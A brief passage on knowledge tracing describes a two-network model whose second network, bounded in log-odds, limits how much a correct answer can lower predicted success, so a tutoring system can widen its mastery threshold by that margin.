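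In knowledge tracing, the first network could model the usual effect of correct answers, and the second could model the exceptions. If the second network's output could vary by at most 0.2 on the log-odds scale, changing a wrong answer to a correct one could not lower the predicted chance of success by more than five percentage points. A tutor could then allow for that margin in its mastery threshold.
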